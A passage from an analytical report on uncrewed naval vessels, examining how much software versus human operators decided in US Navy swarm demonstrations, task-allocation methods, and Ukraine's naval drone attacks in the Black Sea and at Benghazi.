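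It is also unclear how much Sea Hunter decided for itself during RIMPAC. Leidos says that, besides returning to San Diego autonomously, the ship demonstrated "autonomous surveillance" and worked both with other ships and alone. Leidos's summary could mean that software picked out vessels in a camera image while people chose where the ship went, or that the software chose where to look, which would be a form of mission autonomy.

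### Who controlled the weapons?

American USVs have fired weapons in tests since at least 2021, when Ranger launched an SM-6 missile. In July 2026, Division 32 carried out the Navy's first live-fire exercise with a GARC during the deliberate sinking of the retired warship Peleliu off Hawaii, as Barrett reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026).

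Barrett's account doesn't establish what the GARC fired or who gave the command. The division's commander, Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein, said her team was thrilled to provide an unusual view of the Peleliu, so filming the ship was evidently part of the job. Operators can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar, and they can control several boats individually or as a swarm. A boat that follows a target has some navigation autonomy, but a person has already picked the target, and following it takes much less autonomy than deciding to shoot.

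The human role is clearer in another firing connected with RIMPAC. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported that it and Saildrone, the vessel's builder, launched two rounds from an uncrewed Surveyor in coordination with the Roosevelt's strike group. The weapons used the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System, which the company describes as "a remotely operated combat system". This description suggests that a person away from the vessel operated the weapons. The demonstration shows that an uncrewed boat can carry and launch missiles, but provides no evidence that its software can choose a target.

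The Navy's best-known USV operations of 2026 took place off Iran. The known operator was Task Force 59, which is outside the three California squadrons. The US 5th Fleet uses it to bring uncrewed systems and AI into its work in the Middle East. In late March, the task force began fielding Corsairs, 24-foot boats built by the Texas company Saronic, in the region. In June, one of them rescued two Army aviators whose helicopter had crashed off Oman. A military spokesman told Reuters that the boat carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up (gCaptain, *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz*, 2026).

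The spokesman said that Task Force 59 "operated" the rescue boat, which tells us which organisation controlled it, but not whether somebody steered it to the aviators by camera or gave it a position and let it navigate there itself. Either method would be sensible, because the Corsair can work autonomously or under remote supervision, and the aviators could have climbed aboard in both cases.

On 12 July three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command called it the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat, according to Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026). The Corsairs were one-way boats, so each destroyed itself in the attack.

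Neither Military Times nor gCaptain reports who steered the boats or whether anybody could call them off at the end. Central Command credited only its "forces", which doesn't establish that Task Force 59 controlled the boats, although it already had Corsairs nearby. The target was a maintenance facility, which doesn't move, so planners could choose it before launch and either give the boats its position or have operators steer them to it by video. In neither case would the software have to search for something to attack. The strike shows that the Navy's small boats can be useful in war, but it isn't evidence of engagement autonomy.

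### Four boats become hundreds

The number of boats has grown much faster than the public information about how people supervise them. Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander told a conference that the Navy's small USVs went from four to "close to 400" during 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. He expected uncrewed vessels to make up about 45 percent of the surface force by 2045. Naval News reported that Miller has spoken of up to 30 medium USVs and thousands of small ones in the Indo-Pacific by 2030.

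Even if only a fraction of these boats were at sea at once, they would need many watchkeepers. Keeping one operator on watch around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so 100 boats with an operator each would need more than 400 people for the watch alone. With one operator for every ten boats, the Navy would need about 40. It hasn't published the ratio it intends to use, but the saving is large enough that it will probably want one person to watch several boats. Software would then have to make more of the decisions about which boat does what, even on a mission that lasted only an afternoon. The number of boats may therefore create at least as much pressure to give software more discretion as their endurance does.

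The Navy also wants more of the larger ships. Its short-lived Modular Attack Surface Craft programme sought vessels that could carry weapons or sensors in containers. The Navy wanted them to deploy for weeks and work either with crewed groups or independently, according to budget documents quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Working independently for weeks is much closer to ACTUV's original idea than staying beside a carrier.

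According to Military Times, Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchases of robotic systems, said the programme closed because it suited one specific mission and quantity, while the fleet wanted ships for many kinds of work. Under the replacement, companies bring nearly production-ready ships, test them on the water and then compete for orders, without a year of prototyping first.

In September the Navy split its order for 30 medium USVs equally among Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic. Ceder reported that Leidos also completed the tests but was not selected. The Navy has worked with Leidos's ships and software the longest, so some of what its sailors have learned about supervising Sea Hunter and Seahawk may not apply to the new vessels.

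In *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines why the Navy took so long to get this far. The report draws on interviews with more than 200 officials and visits to squadrons and research centres. It is the public version of a classified report from March 2025, so its findings predate most of the growth in small boats.

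GAO blames turnover among senior leaders for much of the delay. The Navy had recognised for more than a decade that it needed to reorganise, but its priorities kept changing as leaders left. Another problem was that the Navy funded surface ships, submarines and aircraft through separate channels, where uncrewed systems had to compete with expensive crewed ships that already had powerful supporters. The separate channels also made it hard to pay for things that many vehicles need, such as sensors and control software.

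The Navy also set detailed requirements too early for its planned large USV and a large underwater vehicle. GAO found that this led to long delays and to vessels that were less relevant by the time they arrived. It recommended that the Navy manage uncrewed systems as one portfolio and improve designs in stages as users try them. The Navy agreed orally, and later in 2025 it put one executive in charge of buying these systems. The 2026 competition for medium USVs, which includes tests before purchase, looks like a step toward what GAO recommended.

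The Navy mostly had trouble getting vessels at all, and none of the reasons in the public version of GAO's report concerns how much freedom the software should have. The Navy is now buying vessels before it has settled how to command them. Admiral Daryl Caudle, its most senior officer, said in February 2026 that he wasn't ready to release a strategy for uncrewed systems because the Navy was still working out the command structure. According to Breaking Defense, a draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Navy to confirm that it has developed a concept of operations, its plan for using the vessels, before it accepts delivery of a USV.

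## How do swarming boats divide work among themselves?

For one sailor to watch ten boats, software has to decide most of what each boat does. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds the US Navy's scientific work, showed how this might work in two demonstrations in Virginia, on the James River in 2014 and in the lower Chesapeake Bay in 2016. Both used CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that uses some technology from Mars rovers. The software comes with radar and cameras in a kit that fits almost any small boat.

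| | James River, 2014 | Chesapeake Bay, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | Up to 13 | 4 |
| Control | Some autonomous, some remote | Autonomous, with a human supervisor |
| Task | Escort a ship, then surround an intruder | Patrol a harbour approach, then inspect and trail intruders |
| Test period | Two weeks in August | 6 September to 3 October |
| Division of work | Software on each boat chose separately | Software shared out tasks among the boats |
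| Left to people | Any weapons fire, and stepping in if a boat misbehaved | Supervision and unusual cases |

### Thirteen boats on the James River

In 2014 the boats escorted a valuable ship until a simulated enemy appeared, then sped off and surrounded the enemy. The Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014) says that as many as 13 boats operated "using either autonomous or remote control", but doesn't say how much they relied on each.

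A Navy photo caption published by Federal News Network describes eight unmanned target boats, the kind the Navy uses to play attackers in exercises, moving to block the river. Another, at NDU Press, describes four such boats as "remotely operated". If people steered all eight, and the eight count toward the 13, only five boats were autonomous. A claim by Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works for the Navy, fits this reading. It said of a separate demonstration in 2016 that, to its knowledge, six autonomous vessels had never before swarmed at "tactically relevant speeds", which would be an odd claim if 13 had done so two years earlier.

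However, Anderson (2014) reports in *First-of-a-Kind Anti-swarm Technology Protects U.S. Navy Ships* that all 13 boats carried CARACaS, so operators may have switched some of them between modes. Five is only a plausible guess.

ONR said a sailor supervising the mission would have to initiate any weapons fire. The boats carried .50-calibre weapons and several non-lethal devices, including flashing lights and a microwave beam. According to Anderson, one sailor could monitor a boat that normally takes three or four people to drive. The sailor would watch a map with a radar overlay and step in only if the boat didn't respond as expected. Each system also had a kill switch.

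Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then head of naval research, expected the technology to be operational within a year. More than two years later, ONR was planning further development before scheduling another test, Defense Daily reported.

The 2014 boats also divided their work less than the word "swarm" suggests. According to Defense Daily, each boat decided on its own whether to escort the ship or encircle the intruder. Boats that all react to the same intruder can look well coordinated, but when each one chooses separately, they might all leave the ship.

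### Four boats in the Chesapeake Bay

Task-sharing was the main advance in 2016. Inside Defense reported that four boats patrolled an area the size of a harbour. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) and a technical account by Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), who worked on the software, describe roughly this sequence:

1. The boats detect other vessels with radar and cameras and pool what they find in a common picture of the area.
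2. The software compares the picture with the mission and lists what needs doing. An unknown vessel, for example, needs inspecting.
3. The software divides the list among the boats. One boat approaches the unknown vessel while others help to track it or keep patrolling.
4. Software classifies the vessel as harmless or suspicious, partly from camera images.
5. If the vessel is suspicious, a boat trails it.
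6. When a vessel appears or leaves, or one of the boats develops a fault, the software draws up a new list and divides it again.

Robert Brizzolara, who ran the programme for ONR, described one run to reporters. A hostile vessel entered the area, and the software assigned one boat to trail it. A few minutes later a second hostile vessel arrived, and the software assigned a second boat.

Wolf and colleagues write that nobody had to give the boats tasks during the mission. JPL's *USV Swarm II Demo, 2016* (2016) goes further and says that CARACaS eliminated "the need for an operator in the loop". But a supervisor received status updates throughout and could handle exceptions. In this report's terms, the group had navigation and mission autonomy under supervision. The mission autonomy was narrow, because people had chosen the area and the software had four main behaviours (patrol, track, inspect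 and trail), none of which involves firing a weapon.

This is the best public evidence that software can divide work among full-sized naval boats, but it comes from the people who built and paid for the system, and the intruders were role-players.

### One assignment by hand

Boats can agree on who does what without a leader and without sharing their plans. *Swarms of Pirates* (Vander Hook, Seto and colleagues, 2022) describes how JPL and the Navy did this with CARACaS on 8-metre target boats, which had to move in formation like attacking speedboats. A person steered an imaginary lead boat with a joystick, and the real boats took up positions around it.

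Each boat broadcast only its operating mode, position and velocity, between three and ten times a second. The computer on every boat then solved the same problem with the same data and therefore got the same answer. The problem was to match boats to places in the formation so that the total cost of getting there was as low as possible:

minimise *c*(boat 1, its place) + *c*(boat 2, its place) + …

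Here *c* is the cost of sending a particular boat to a particular place, such as the boat's travel time. The software used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching workers to jobs.

The same rule can be applied to a harbour patrol. Suppose that boats A, B and C are on patrol when two unknown vessels appear at once. These are the travel times in minutes:

| | To contact 1 | To contact 2 |
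|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 4 | 5 |
| Boat B | 6 | 12 |
| Boat C | 11 | 9 |

There are six ways to send one boat to each contact and leave the third on patrol:

| Goes to contact 1 | Goes to contact 2 | Keeps patrolling | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 16 |
| A | C | B | 13 |
| **B** | **A** | **C** | **11** |
| B | C | A | 15 |
| C | A | B | 16 |
| C | B | A | 23 |

Boat A is closest to both contacts. If it went to contact 1, the closer of the two, boat C would take nine minutes to reach contact 2. The best plan is to send A to contact 2 and B to contact 1.

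Now suppose that contact 2 appears two minutes after contact 1. Boat A has already set off for contact 1 and is two minutes away from it, but six from contact 2. If the other times haven't changed, the best plan is for A to carry on and for C to take contact 2, for a total of 11 minutes. If C's engine fails at that moment, A and B have to cover both contacts. The best total is now 12 minutes, so A turns round for contact 2 and B takes contact 1, without an order from anyone ashore.

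People still influence the result by choosing what the software minimises. If contact 1 is much closer to the harbour, a designer might count each minute of delay there three times. In the original example, the software would then send A to contact 1 and C to contact 2, because that plan would total 21, against 23 for the plan that used to be best.

The method also depends on the boats having the same data. Suppose B and C have an old position for A, from which A would need eight minutes to reach contact 2. They calculate that A should take contact 1 and C contact 2. Boat A uses its true position and calculates that it should take contact 2 and B contact 1. As a result, A and C both go to contact 2, and no boat goes to contact 1. Old data can also cause collisions, since a boat at 25 knots travels about 64 metres in five seconds.

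Vander Hook and colleagues say their boats agreed largely because they had identical data. The only safety violations during their checks came from occasional radio timeouts. In one long run, the base station apparently lost contact with three boats, but the test continued because the boats could still communicate with each other. The gap was short, though, and the boats were following a formation command that a person had already given.

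The group tested up to four boats at a time between 2017 and 2020. During one week in July 2018, the boats changed formation 37 times, taking between 1.6 and 12.9 times the theoretical minimum, with a median of 4.0. These ratios overstate how slow the changes were, because the minimum assumes that boats travel in straight lines and ignores turning and the need to avoid each other. In the final test in 2019, the boats never entered each other's safety zones.

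The tests are much weaker evidence about a patrol in busy water. The boats couldn't detect anything that wasn't broadcasting its position to them, and the range was closed to the public. People chose the maximum speed and the direction of travel to suit the waves. Each boat carried a safety driver except in the most aggressive tests.

Those drivers and other observers sometimes distrusted the fastest solution. The software might send a boat back through the formation and into a hairpin turn, which operators called the "Crazy Ivan". They preferred the boat to slow down until its new place in the formation reached it, even if that took longer. A supervisor who can't tell a clever manoeuvre from a malfunction will struggle to know when to intervene.

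### Combining behaviours by weight

MOOS-IvP, an open-source software package for marine robots, takes a different approach to steering. Each boat runs several "behaviours", such as following a target, avoiding collisions and staying inside an area. Each behaviour scores the possible headings and speeds, and the boat takes the action with the highest weighted total. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, give the general rule. If *r* is an action, *f* is a behaviour's score for it and *w* is the behaviour's weight, the boat chooses the *r* that maximises:

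*w*₁*f*₁(*r*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*r*) + …

Suppose that a boat is trailing a suspicious vessel when a ferry crosses its path.

| Action | Score for trailing | Score for avoiding the ferry | Total with equal weights | Total if trailing counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 100 | 20 | 120 | 320 |
| Turn right | 70 | 90 | 160 | 300 |
| Stop | 10 | 100 | 110 | 130 |

A boat that gives equal weight to trailing another vessel and avoiding a collision turns away from a ferry in its path, but if trailing counts three times as much, it holds course toward the ferry. Gonzalez and colleagues guard against this by adding a separate filter that overrides the boat's controls when a collision is imminent. In their trials, they set the filter to keep the boats 13 metres apart.

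Weighted scores tell a boat how to move, but they don't by themselves settle which boats should do which job. Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin (2025), in *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming*, add a layer for that. Each boat keeps an "opinion" of each job, which is a number that goes up when the job looks like a good choice for that boat. It also receives its neighbours' opinions. In simplified form, an opinion *z* changes at the rate:

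−*dz* + *uS* + *b*

The first term pulls the opinion back toward zero, so *d* measures resistance to forming a strong opinion. *S* is the combined influence of the neighbours, *u* is how much weight the boat gives that influence, and *b* is the information the boat has gathered itself.

The designer can set *S* to make boats either copy their neighbours or spread out across tasks. Suppose a boat's own sensors favour intercepting an intruder, with *b* = 0.3. Two neighbours already favour intercepting, and the designer wants the boats to spread out, so *uS* = −0.5. If *d* = 1 and these values stay constant, the boat's opinion of intercepting settles at −0.2, and it stays behind to guard the ship.

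This approach avoids one weakness of the matching method because boats don't need to agree about their surroundings before they decide. A boat can respond to a neighbour's preference without having seen what caused it. However, the group may settle on a reasonable division of work that isn't the best one.

Paine and colleagues tested the method on two fleets of small research boats, ten Herons and six SR-Surveyors, with up to nine boats in a mission. The boats did three quite different tasks: collecting environmental samples, protecting a valuable vessel and playing capture the flag. The researchers report that the method was useful in all three, and that the earlier studies they compare their work with used six or fewer robots. The variety is encouraging, but the method's designers ran these tests, and none shows that a group can work for days.

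Gonzalez and colleagues later had eight boats "rescue" 40 simulated swimmers on a river without a collision. No central computer coordinated the boats. They operated in an area of 100 by 60 metres and received the swimmers' positions through a simulated sensor.

### Boats from different makers

The four boats in the Chesapeake Bay all ran CARACaS. The Pentagon has since tried to direct groups of vehicles from several manufacturers, which is harder. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones and software to control them.

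During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea, which makes the GARC, the other. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water, was rescued and declined medical attention.

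A person with direct knowledge of the incidents told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

JPL's target boats divided control in a similar way. CARACaS requested a speed and heading, and a separate controller, which JPL couldn't change, worked the throttle and rudder. Vander Hook and colleagues found this productive because each team could concentrate on its own part. But the division can also lead to mismatches between the systems. The outside software may treat a boat as moving after its engine has stopped, or an engine may respond to a command that should have been cancelled. Either could cause an accident like those off California, though Reuters doesn't report the exact sequence of faults.

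After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. L3Harris was one of several companies whose software controlled some of the vessels. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident, and the company said it stood behind the product's safety.

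### How long have groups worked together?

The public demonstrations are short. ONR's tests were spread over two weeks in 2014 and four weeks in 2016, but its releases don't give the longest time that the boats worked together without stopping. Most of the formation changes that Vander Hook and colleagues plot took less than five minutes.

The tests were short partly because of their cost. Each one needed access to a base, a full-time safety operator for every boat, a fully staffed operations centre and some of the software's developers. Their length therefore doesn't show whether the software would have failed later.

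Longer deployments don't clearly show vessels dividing work among themselves either. MARTAC's T38 spent eight days at sea, but it was alone. The strongest candidate is the Navy's group of four medium and large USVs, which spent about five months on a Pacific deployment in 2023 and 2024. Public accounts describe these ships as navigating mostly by software, but don't establish that software divided work among them.

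Paine and colleagues mention another possible counterexample, the Argo programme, whose thousands of floats measure the world's oceans. The floats last for years, but each one drifts, dives and surfaces on its own schedule. They cover the ocean together without needing to reassign a job when one of them fails.

The Navy has been interested in combining long endurance with group coordination. JPL's *Autonomy Integration For The US Navy Griffin Demonstration* describes a project that aimed to control several USVs together "in long duration, complex mission scenarios", but this description is not evidence that they completed a long mission. A group working for a week would have to keep its common picture accurate through radio dropouts and divide the work again each time a boat developed a fault. An endurance record for a single vessel is not evidence that a group could do either.

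## How much did Ukraine's naval drones decide for themselves in the Black Sea?

Ukraine has sent groups of uncrewed boats into battle since 2022. People seem to have made most of the decisions about which boat did what, whereas software made them in the Chesapeake Bay demonstration. Software can hold a boat's course on the long trip to the target, but operators choose the target and often steer the last stretch by video. A Reuters report that TRT World carried in 2025 described Ukraine's boats as "primarily remote-controlled".

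### Two services and their boats

Ukraine's military intelligence agency and its domestic security service, the SBU, run separate naval drone programmes. Most public information about how the drones are controlled comes from the military intelligence agency, because its naval drone unit, Group 13, has given several interviews.

Group 13 uses the Magura family. The Magura V5 is a 5.5-metre ramming boat that sits half a metre above the water, cruises at 22 knots and can reach 42, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Navy Missile Corvette In Drone Boat Attack*. It can carry 320 kilograms. Its market price is about $250,000, though Group 13's commander, who goes by "Thirteen", says his unit pays much less (Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025)). The V6 has a machine-gun turret on a catamaran hull for a steadier base. The larger V7 carries air-to-air missiles. In July 2026 Group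 13 used new Maguras that carried small camera-guided aircraft to hit radar equipment in Crimea, according to BlackSeaNews' *Новітні морські платформи Magura, оснащені FPV, уразили два радіолокаційні об'єкти окупантів*.

The SBU has the Sea Baby and the Mamai. In *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, Sutton (2026) groups the newer Sea Baby II with boats known as Sargan-3000 and Sea Wolf. Some have a remotely operated gun, and one that washed up in Romania had electronic warfare equipment.

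"Magura" stands for Maritime Autonomous Guard Unmanned Robotic Apparatus, but human operators control the boats with joysticks. The consoles for the V5 and V7 are the size of a suitcase and have screens and safety switches, according to an Associated Press interview in the Milwaukee Independent. The Magura's maker says the boats communicate by satellite or through a mesh radio network with an airborne relay. In a mesh network, each radio can pass on messages for the others.

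In a 2024 CNN interview, republished by Egypt Independent, a Group 13 pilot gave the clearest account of which parts of a mission are automated and which a pilot controls. He said operators can program the long journey across the Black Sea in advance. A pilot constantly monitors the boat over Starlink, the satellite internet service, and often steers the final run by hand.

Some physical evidence comes from a stray boat that Greek fishermen found in a sea cave at Lefkada in May 2026, moving in circles with its engine running. It had a camera at its highest point and a Starlink terminal beside it (The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026)). Radio Svoboda's *У МЗС України вибачилися перед Грецією через морський дрон біля Лефкади* reports that the Greek general staff later confirmed that the boat was Ukrainian and that its operators had used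 it against ships linked to Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries oil despite sanctions.

The first reports called the Lefkada drone a Magura, but Flash's *Νέα στοιχεία για το drone-καμικάζι της Λευκάδας* identifies it as a Mamai and reports that the Magura's maker denied building it. Water in the steering system had probably made it lose control. Its equipment fits the pilots' description of live video over a satellite link, but we can't tell from a camera and an antenna how much of the steering the software did.

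### How a group attack works

An attack starts with a transit of several hours, often at night. Operators can leave the steering to an autopilot during this stage, since the sea is mostly open and the route is known.

The boats may then have to wait for a warship to leave port. By late 2025 Russian warships often went no more than 25 miles from port, fired their missiles and returned, according to Group 13's commander. At 20 knots that round trip takes just over two hours. Boats that left a harbour 130 miles away when the ship sailed would take about five hours to arrive, so they have to be nearby already. The hunt for one warship can last days, and operators must concentrate throughout, according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*.

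The last stage is short. Thirteen says a ship's radar typically detects a Magura only when it is a few kilometres away. At 42 knots, the boat covers three kilometres in a little over two minutes.

The first boats often aim for the stern, where the propellers and rudders are. This matters because some targets are about as fast as the boats. The missile corvette Ivanovets could make 41 knots, so a Magura chasing it from a nautical mile behind would need an hour to catch up. Once the ship has stopped, later boats can aim for a hole that an earlier one made. Warships have watertight compartments so that one hole floods only part of the hull, but a second charge in the same place can break the walls behind it.

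### Four attacks

The times in the table are estimates from distance and speed, and they assume that the boats started from the coast.

| | Sevastopol, October 2022 | Ivanovets, February 2024 | Helicopters, December 2024 | Benghazi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 6 to 8 | 10, according to the operator | Unpublished | 7, according to the SBU |
| Distance | Almost 300 km | Over 130 miles (210 km) | Unpublished | Unknown |
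| Time under way | 10 hours or more | 5 hours or more | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Steering | Operators, by satellite | Programmed transit possible, pilots at the end | Probably operators | Unpublished |
| Coordination | Operators directed boats to targets | Pilots attacked in succession | Unpublished | Boats attacked in succession |
| Result | Two warships damaged | Corvette sunk | Two shot down, one damaged | Corvette sunk, cargo ship damaged |
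| Evidence beyond Ukrainian agencies | Video, outside analysis | Video, Russian confirmation of the sinking | None in the accounts cited here | Satellite images, verified video |

On 29 October 2022, drone boats and aerial drones attacked the Russian fleet in Sevastopol together. GeoConfirmed, a group that checks war footage, counted six to eight boats, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* (2022). Other accounts differ on how many drones were at sea and how many were in the air. *EX-NAVY CAPTAIN*, an interview about the attack, gives seven at sea and nine in the air, while Baird Maritime's *Mass drone attack on Russian Navy's Black Sea Fleet* reports a Russian claim to have destroyed nine at sea and seven in the air.

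The nearest coast Ukraine held was almost 300 kilometres away. bne IntelliNews reconstructed a route on which the boats probably stayed beyond radar range until they turned east, about 20 kilometres from the harbour entrance. The rest of the run would have taken around 40 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the whole trip would have taken at least ten hours.

The boats' satellite terminals let operators watch the scene live and send boats to the most important targets (Defense Update's *Coordinated Drone Attack Targets the Russian Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol*). The terminals relied on Starlink, whose coverage near Crimea became the subject of a dispute. Gairola and Pape (2022), writing for Janes, judged from the footage that a frigate and a mine-clearance ship appeared to have been hit. Baird Maritime identifies them as the Admiral Makarov and the Ivan Golubets and reports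 that both stayed afloat. Ukraine didn't comment at the time, so most of what was known came from video and Russia.

The attack on the Ivanovets, on the night of 31 January 2024, is unusual because both sides agree that the ship sank, though they disagree about the number of hits. Oleniak reports in *Ukrainian drone operator reveals details of destroying Russian boat Ivanovets* that Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, claimed six hits and that a drone pilot told CNN ten boats took part. A Russian Telegram channel reported three hits.

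TWZ also counted three hits in the video. The first boat approached from starboard, turned sharply and hit the stern. A second zigzagged through gunfire and hit the stern from the port side. A third struck amidships, where an earlier boat had opened a gash. Neither of the first two hits was amidships in TWZ's description, so the edited video may leave out at least one more. The video therefore supports a figure above three but doesn't confirm six.

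Group 13's commander says that boats with R-73 missiles shot down two Mi-8 helicopters and damaged a third on 31 December 2024. He also says that V7s with American-made Sidewinders shot down two Su-30 fighters in May 2025, but the Associated Press mentions only one jet. Both reports rely on military intelligence for these claims, and neither gives the number of boats, the distance or the name of anyone who saw the aircraft fall.

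The R-73 and the Sidewinder are heat-seeking missiles, which lock on to a hot object such as an engine and guide themselves after launch. The Sidewinder has worked this way since the 1950s, and it can be used without giving the boat or its software authority to choose a target. The V7's console suggests that a person fires the missile, although no published account describes the full firing sequence.

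### Seven boats at Benghazi

In July 2026 Ukraine's SBU said that its Mamai boats had hit two tankers in the Black Sea while Russian aircraft bombed and machine-gunned the boats (Sofokleous10's *Ουκρανικά drones, όμοια με αυτό της Λευκάδας, αποφεύγουν ρωσικά πυρά* (2026)). In September boats struck the port of Sochi for the first time (Altman's *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi* (2026)). But the year's best-documented group attack was in the Mediterranean, where boats sank the Russian corvette Merkury at a quay in Benghazi, Libya, on 22 November.

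Satellite images show the ship capsized with only its bow above water. Reuters verified the SBU's footage of the corvette and of the Angara, a cargo ship that another boat hit offshore, according to *Ukraine sinks Russian warship in Libya as conflict spreads beyond Europe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. One boat failed to explode. The National's *What do we know about the strike on Libya's Benghazi port?* (2026) matched a photograph of it to the part of the harbour where the others exploded, and Sutton identified the boat as one of the Sea Baby II family. No comparable evidence supports Ukraine's claim that a helicopter went down with the ship.

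The SBU says it used seven boats. Two eastern Libyan officials said their side destroyed at least four and two hit the corvette (ETV Bharat's *Suspected Ukrainian Sea Drones Hit Russian Warship At Benghazi Naval Base* (2026)). Adding the one that struck the Angara also gives seven. The match may be a coincidence, because residents saw three boats attack the corvette and other Libyan sources reported more than 20 interceptions, according to Eurasia Review's *Libya Says Suspected Drone Boat Hit Russian Ship Near Benghazi* (2026).

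Nobody outside the operation seems to know how long the boats were under way. The SBU says a "mothership" launched them at sea, while the Libyan officials said they came from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, think a mothership is more likely than not, but note that the SBU would have good reason to mislead people about it. The trip from Misrata, where Ukrainian drone specialists reportedly worked, would have covered around 250 nautical miles and taken more than 11 hours at 22 knots, while boats launched from a ship just over the horizon could have arrived in under an hour.

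The SBU also hasn't said whether people or software steered the boats. Its statement that they "located the targets, and struck them" could describe software searching for targets or a pilot watching a screen. The video includes thermal-camera views from boats closing on the corvette, which the boats had to transmit before they blew up. So at least some of them had a working video link very late in the attack. Somebody could probably watch, which makes remote steering plausible, but a video link doesn't prove that anyone was sending commands back.

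### Who divided the work?

The boats at Benghazi arrived one after another, and so did those that sank the Ivanovets. Euromaidan Press described the Ivanovets boats as "swarming robot boats". An attack coordinated by software that shares out targets can look exactly the same from outside as one coordinated by pilots talking to each other in a room.

Accounts of other missions suggest that human pilots controlled the boats from a shared room. About two weeks after the Ivanovets sank, Group 13's boats were heading for a different target when new intelligence placed the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov near them. Operators quickly redirected the boats and sank the ship. By this report's definitions, changing the target was a major mission decision. To make it themselves, the boats would have needed both the intelligence and permission to abandon their assigned target.

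In March 2024 the corvette Sergei Kotov tried to escape by manoeuvring between civilian vessels in the Kerch Strait. Five boats immobilised it and then sank it, according to Thirteen. He doesn't specify how the pilots kept track of the corvette at night, when a mistake could have meant hitting a civilian vessel, but he gives no sign that Group 13 had left that judgement to software.

A human operator also chooses which boat to sacrifice. When barges or old ships block the way and the operator decides that a boat can't get past, he orders the first one to detonate and clear a path for the rest. In the James River tests, by contrast, each boat's software chose its own role.

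Software may still do some coordination that nobody has described. For example, the boats could share their positions over a mesh network, and their autopilots could use those positions to keep them apart on the way. That would resemble the position-sharing that JPL tested, but it would not let the boats assign themselves targets.

### What the software can do

| Function | Documented by late 2026 | Advertised or expected |
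|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Programmed transits, and tight turns on autopilot in a demonstration | "Autonomous" in the Magura's full name |
| Target recognition | A search that is "part operator, part AI" | Boats that search alone and tell warships from civilian vessels |
| Terminal guidance | Often by hand, with software's share unpublished | Boats that make more of the decisions |

Thirteen gave the "part operator, part AI" description to the Associated Press in December 2025. It could mean that software marks anything shaped like a ship and the operator identifies it, or that software ranks the candidates. In both cases a person still takes part in the search, and Thirteen described the independent version as a future development. He also said that Ukraine has a "huge amount" of data from operations for training such software, which makes the ambition credible. No account of an attack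 through November 2026 establishes that Ukraine has used the independent version.

It is less clear how much software controlled terminal guidance, which means steering in the last moments before impact. The pilot told CNN that people "often" control the final run by hand, which implies that they sometimes don't. In those cases, the software might hold the last heading, steer to a fixed position, or follow the ship's image in the camera. These methods differ greatly in how much the software decides.

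A fixed position would have been enough to hit the Merkury, which was tied to a quay, but a moving ship is harder to hit. A boat at 42 knots needs about 46 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and in that time a ship at 20 knots moves some 475 metres. The Ivanovets was 56 metres long, so at those speeds a boat aimed at its earlier position would miss by several ship lengths. Pilots can aim ahead and correct as the ship turns. Software that follows an image could do this too, but it would have to keep track of the right ship through spray, smoke and darkness. It might do this without choosing which ship to attack.

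### How Russia has responded

Remote control needs a radio link, so jamming is the most direct way to attack it. Russia uses electronic warfare to protect its bases, and Thirteen says that his unit studies each base and equips its boats accordingly. PBS reported in August 2026 that Ukraine's drone chief, Robert Brovdi, said Russia was still installing jammers, on a scale that would degrade Starlink to some degree. The attack on Sochi a few weeks later suggests that the jamming hadn't stopped the boats by then. Benghazi is weaker evidence of this because it is far from Russia's defences in the Black Sea.

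Jamming disrupts a boat's control link most near the target. In open air a jammer's signal weakens with the square of distance, so a boat that closes from ten kilometres to one receives about 100 times as much jamming power. A satellite antenna that points upward will reject some of this. If the link still drops for the last five seconds, a ship at 20 knots moves 51 metres without the pilot seeing it, nearly the length of the Ivanovets. This is a strong reason to add automatic terminal guidance, however long the boat has been at sea.

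As a first remedy, an operator could pick a ship on the screen and tell the boat to keep following it if the picture disappears. This wouldn't require software that finds its own targets. The boat would then be unmonitored for only a few seconds, but during that time nobody could call off the attack if a ferry crossed its path.

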